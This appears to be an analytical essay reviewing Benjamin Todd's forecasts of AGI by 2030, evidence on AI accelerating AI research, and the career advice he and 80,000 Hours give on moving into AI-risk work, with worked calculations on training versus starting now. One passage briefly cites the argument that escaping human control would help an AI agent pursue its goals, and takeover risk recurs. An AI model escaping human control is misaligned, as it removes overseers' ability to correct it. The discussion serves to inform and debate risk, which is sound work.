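Todd also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. In 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal "for a while". Most forecasters were also right about this, and people who expect AI to remain a useful tool would have predicted the same.

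He is grading his own forecasts, and the informal ones leave room for interpretation. By his count, about three of the March extrapolations were on track and three or four were too slow. His formal forecasts are harder to reinterpret because he recorded them with the panel in advance. Of the five he scored, three fell within his stated range, although the deadlines for some had not yet passed.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

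Todd could be right about benchmarks and still be wrong about AGI by 2030 if AI does little to speed up its own development. OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence on this. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

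OpenAI later estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that performance varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

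If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time, handing 46% of the job to agents would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9, just short of Todd's twofold threshold. The real gain is probably smaller, because people at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

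Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He said it had contributed to a faster launch schedule, according to an interview published on 29 November 2026 and reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

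The newspaper uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could speed up releases without starting the feedback loop Todd describes.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving twice as fast is the best evidence that this has begun. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on its own research and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

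Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, also disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the feedback loop. In November 2026 they discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more capable than any human expert. Introducing their conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at over 50%.

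Erdil doubts that better software alone can take AI that far. With a fixed stock of chips and little new real-world data, AI researchers would have to keep finding large gains in efficiency, and he thinks the evidence that they could is too weak. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly after that, and he gives the same answer to critics who think continual learning will take a separate breakthrough.

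Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. His 2025 estimate of about 35 years was for faster economic growth, so comparing the two doesn't show how far he has changed his mind. In the conversation, he put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 10–20% over the next three years. Even the bottom of that range meets Todd's 10% threshold for AGI before 2030, and the estimate covers only one of the ways AGI could arrive.

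## What the argument implies for careers

A forecast alone can't tell anyone to change jobs. Todd's career advice rests on a longer argument that begins with the forecast:

1. AGI is likely enough to arrive soon that people should plan for it.
2. Its arrival could do enormous harm or good.
3. Few people are working to prevent the harm.
4. People have the most influence in the years before AGI arrives.
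5. Those who could help should therefore move into this work soon.

"The case for AGI by 2030" supports only the claim that AGI may arrive soon, not the claim that one person's work will matter most in the years before 2030. Todd calls those years decisive, but he means that they will largely determine when AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours argued for the second claim separately in its 2025 announcement, saying that people can still shape AGI before laws and norms settle around it.

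In *Why AGI could be here soon*, an 80,000 Hours careers primer he wrote in spring 2025, Todd argues that AI systems that do research could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, which might speed up cancer treatments but also the invention of new weapons. He worries most about losing control of AI, because escaping human control would help an AI agent achieve whatever goal it has, and experts have no widely accepted way to align systems more capable than people. He counts only a few thousand people working full time on the risks. By comparison, about a million work on making AI more capable, he said in May 2026 on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

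The argument also depends on a newcomer's work doing more good than harm. Todd admits in the primer that this is extremely hard to know, and that anyone who feels confident about it probably hasn't thought carefully enough. He adds that some people would do far better work on another problem. So even if every numbered premise is true, a particular reader may have good reason to stay in their current work.

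### The advice in 2025

Todd published *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* on his Substack on 29 April 2025. It opens with the prospect of AI that could speed up science and automate skilled jobs within five years. His answer in the primer depends mainly on how much experience a person has.

Todd advises people with some work experience, roughly those over 25, to spend 20 to 200 hours (at most about five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. If they don't get one, he suggests asking people in the field how to spend the next three to 12 months. He thinks people can move into the field quickly because so few have much expertise in advanced AI.

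Some people at the start of their careers can get a junior job or fellowship immediately, but most will need one to three years to build skills. Todd suggests skills such as policy, machine-learning engineering, information security, communications and running organisations. He chose ones that would also help people find work elsewhere, and he notes that most of the open jobs aren't technical.

Age also affects how much someone should invest in career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that help a person achieve more later. Todd thinks people under 24 should generally focus on building it and people over 30 should generally use what they have. Those in between could do either.

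Todd thinks people should plan for the years after AGI arrives as well as those before it. If it arrived in three to five years, he would expect unusually good opportunities to continue for another one to 10 years, making the planning period four to 15 years. He therefore thinks a year of training that makes someone 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. The person loses a year's output while training, then gains 0.3 of a year's output annually, so they make up the loss after 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, years of work. Including the training, that takes about 4.3 years, close to the shortest period he considers.

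In a similar calculation in 2026, Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would be worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too generous. After a year of training, four years at 1.2 times the original productivity produce 4.8 years' worth of work, less than the five that person could have done without training. Training needs a six-year horizon to break even.

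### 80,000 Hours makes the same bet

80,000 Hours applied this reasoning to itself in March 2025, when it planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its older material online and continue to list other jobs, though more selectively. It still didn't think that everyone trying to do good should work on AI.

Many readers were dismayed when 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them, zdgroff, worked on AI full time but thought the case for prioritising it was too uncertain for a central organisation to back a single cause. About 30% of people in effective altruism had said in a survey that they wouldn't have joined if the movement hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. The charity might therefore lose people it could otherwise have helped.

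Another reader, Rockwell, wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a separate name, because newer groups couldn't quickly replace an adviser with 13 years of experience and a trusted brand. Rockwell also argued that short timelines make some work outside AI more urgent, since the world would need its specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours agreed about the specialists and said the new strategy still covered their work when it related to the risks of advanced AI. He said a separate website was still possible, but the charity had to decide how to use its existing staff. His colleague Arden Koehler accepted that the change might shrink the audience. She hoped it would also attract older people who respond more to urgency, and thought the charity could do more good overall because some careers have so much more impact than others.

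A reader called untanglerfish suggested that, as a safeguard, 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models failed a named test by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing but didn't specify any. The charity has relaxed its wording about when AGI might arrive but kept the strategy. That is defensible, because AGI in 2033 would still justify much of the same work. But without stated criteria, outsiders can't tell how late AGI would have to be before the charity changed course.

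### Planning across three scenarios

By 2026 Todd was paying more attention to the possibility that AGI would come later. In an interview about his rewritten book, *80,000 Hours*, he told Qureshi (2026), a host of the charity's podcast, that he plans for three scenarios, much like those in the October revision. In the short one, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, automated AI research slips to the early 2030s, and in the long one, progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

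Todd thinks it is poor advice for most students to act as if the shortest scenario were certain. Some people recommend this because the world would be least prepared for that scenario, so each person's work might matter most, and because anyone who turned out to be wrong could make new plans later. But a new university student might not graduate before 2029, whereas 10 years in government could make them 10 or even 100 times as influential. They may do more good by preparing for the middle scenario, even though they risk being too late.

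The best year to aim for is the one in which a person's ability to help, multiplied by the value of each contribution, is highest. Ability rises over time, while the value of each contribution falls as more people join the field. Todd describes the best year less precisely, as the point where these two curves cross. If someone's ability grows 30% in a year while the value of each contribution falls 10%, their impact grows by 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17), so waiting still helps. Waiting stops helping once ability grows too slowly to offset the fall. This is why Todd tells established people, who have less left to gain from preparation, to focus more on the short scenario.

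Todd says people in mid-career can sometimes switch within about three months by taking a short course, talking to people at organisations where they might work, and applying widely for jobs and fellowships. He also recommends completing a small project that shows employers what they can do. He warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. People who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a start-up, in government or in another field.

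The choice of roles is wide. In 2026, Todd's broad categories were technical research, government, communications and running organisations. According to surveys by 80,000 Hours, many organisations in the field struggle most to fill operations jobs such as management, accounting and recruitment. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* also listed advocacy, AI security and grantmaking among its AI career paths.

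Todd's example of a successful career change is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and considered staying in the subject. She tried policy work at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved into AI ethics and later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career shows that people without a technical background can become influential. But she got there through a series of jobs, so her example is weak evidence about whether a three-month switch works.

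People who can't change jobs can donate, explain the risks to others, or help build political support for a pause in AI development. Todd is puzzled that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem donate to other causes. He told 80,000 Hours that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Donations could help METR hire people who might otherwise earn very high salaries at AI companies.

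### How much a year is worth when time is short

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people working on AI risk probably neglect projects that take five years or more. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but he gives it a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so the chance that AI arrives first reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

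Ord widened the discount later in 2026, saying in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose between 20% and 50% of its value. It would still be worth far more than a quicker project with a tenth of the impact. He doesn't think each person has to prepare for every date, as long as the field as a whole does. He thinks those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't give it up because AGI might come first.

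One forum reader agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, and argued that work aimed at early AGI is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI often won't be ready in time if AGI comes early. Short timelines may also be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce.

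*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, argues that greater danger doesn't automatically make work to reduce it more valuable. The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 with full automation by 2035 or 2045. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a later date makes extreme concentration of power less likely. A researcher who could reduce the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

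Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Donors probably do more good if AGI comes later, since organisations need time to put large sums to use. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, have the most leverage if AGI is more than 10 years away. Forethought calls the note rough, and its figures depend on contestable judgements about China and political power. But the note gives good reason to doubt that everyone should respond to short timelines in the same way.

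Whether to train before starting work can depend on the value of a year, as this example shows. A graduate can start work now at a productivity of 1, or train for two years and then work at 1.5. The useful time left is three, nine or 20 years, with probabilities based on Todd's odds from October 2026. The other numbers are made up.

| Useful time | Probability | Output if they start now | Output if they train first |
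|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 3 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| 9 years | 30% | 9 | 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 |
| 20 years | 30% | 20 | 18 × 1.5 = 27 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 9.9 | 11.85 |

If every year counts equally, training wins comfortably. But the long scenario dominates that average simply because it contains more years. Suppose instead that each scenario offers the same total opportunity to do good, so that a year is worth more when there are fewer of them. Starting now then captures all of the opportunity in every scenario and scores 1. Training captures half of it in the short scenario but more than all of it in the others, because the graduate works at a higher rate:

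0.4 × (1.5 ÷ 3) + 0.3 × (10.5 ÷ 9) + 0.3 × (27 ÷ 20) = 0.955

Starting now comes out slightly ahead. Training first would come out ahead if it raised productivity to 1.6 instead of 1.5, or if the short scenario had a probability below about 34%, with the rest split evenly between the other two. At 10%, Todd's minimum probability of AGI before 2030, training first would score 1.18 against 1 for starting now. A 10% chance may be enough to justify working on AI risk, but in this example it isn't enough to justify skipping the training.

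The example also assumes that people learn nothing at work. Todd thinks a job in the field is often the best way to build career capital, and a graduate who could reach 1.5 as quickly at work would have no reason to train first. Many won't get such a job, however. His advice to apply before committing to training is therefore sensible, because applying takes little effort and shows graduates whether they can get a job without it.

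### The costs of moving early

Hurried career changes could fill the field with beginners and leave it short of people to guide them. Forethought expects a shortage of talent more than of money if AGI comes soon, because organisations would have little time to train new researchers. Experienced managers from other industries can help with hiring and finance, as Todd suggests, but they lack the judgement about AI research that takes years to develop. He notes that people who followed his call to work on AI in 2016 now often hold senior posts in research teams, charities and government. Their success supports moving early, but reaching those posts took them up to 10 years.

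New skills may lose their value quickly as well. Qureshi asked Todd whether AI would soon automate the research and engineering jobs he recommends. Todd replied that the remaining human work becomes more valuable until AI can do nearly all of it. Software engineers, for example, now spend more time checking AI-written code. This helps people who already have that skill, but if someone needs two years to learn it, AI may be able to do the checking too by then.

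The advice could also harm people's careers if AGI comes late. Todd suggests that undecided people try the field for five years, because AI will matter anyway and they can probably return to their old careers. He gives no figures for how many people do return. On the SuperDataScience podcast, he recommended planning a preferred path, some nearby alternatives and a fallback in case everything goes wrong. A fallback limits the damage, but it doesn't restore lost seniority or income. The primer also warns that thinking about catastrophe every day can be overwhelming.

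Talk of imminent AGI may draw people into building it, though Todd expects safety work to grow by a larger proportion. If 100 readers joined each field, safety work would grow by 2%, from 5,000 people, and AI development by only 0.01%, from a million. This comparison may understate the effect on AI development, because only a small fraction of the million work at the leading companies, where one exceptional researcher might speed up progress much more than the average recruit.

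Some safety jobs are at those same companies. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that they have some of the strongest safety teams and can put new methods directly into their products. But he thinks people should be suspicious when the most helpful job is also at a famous company that pays very well. He wants anyone who takes such a job to have a specific plan, and suggests writing down in advance what would make them reconsider. He also says that people rarely last long at a company whose mission they oppose, and that nearly everyone especially worried about safety has left OpenAI.

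Safety research can itself speed up AI. Training models on human ratings, for instance, made them safer to use but also much more useful, which attracted more investment. Todd accepts this speedup because he thinks AI would advance very quickly even without safety research. He concedes that accepting it makes no sense for anyone who believes that aligning or controlling advanced AI is impossible.
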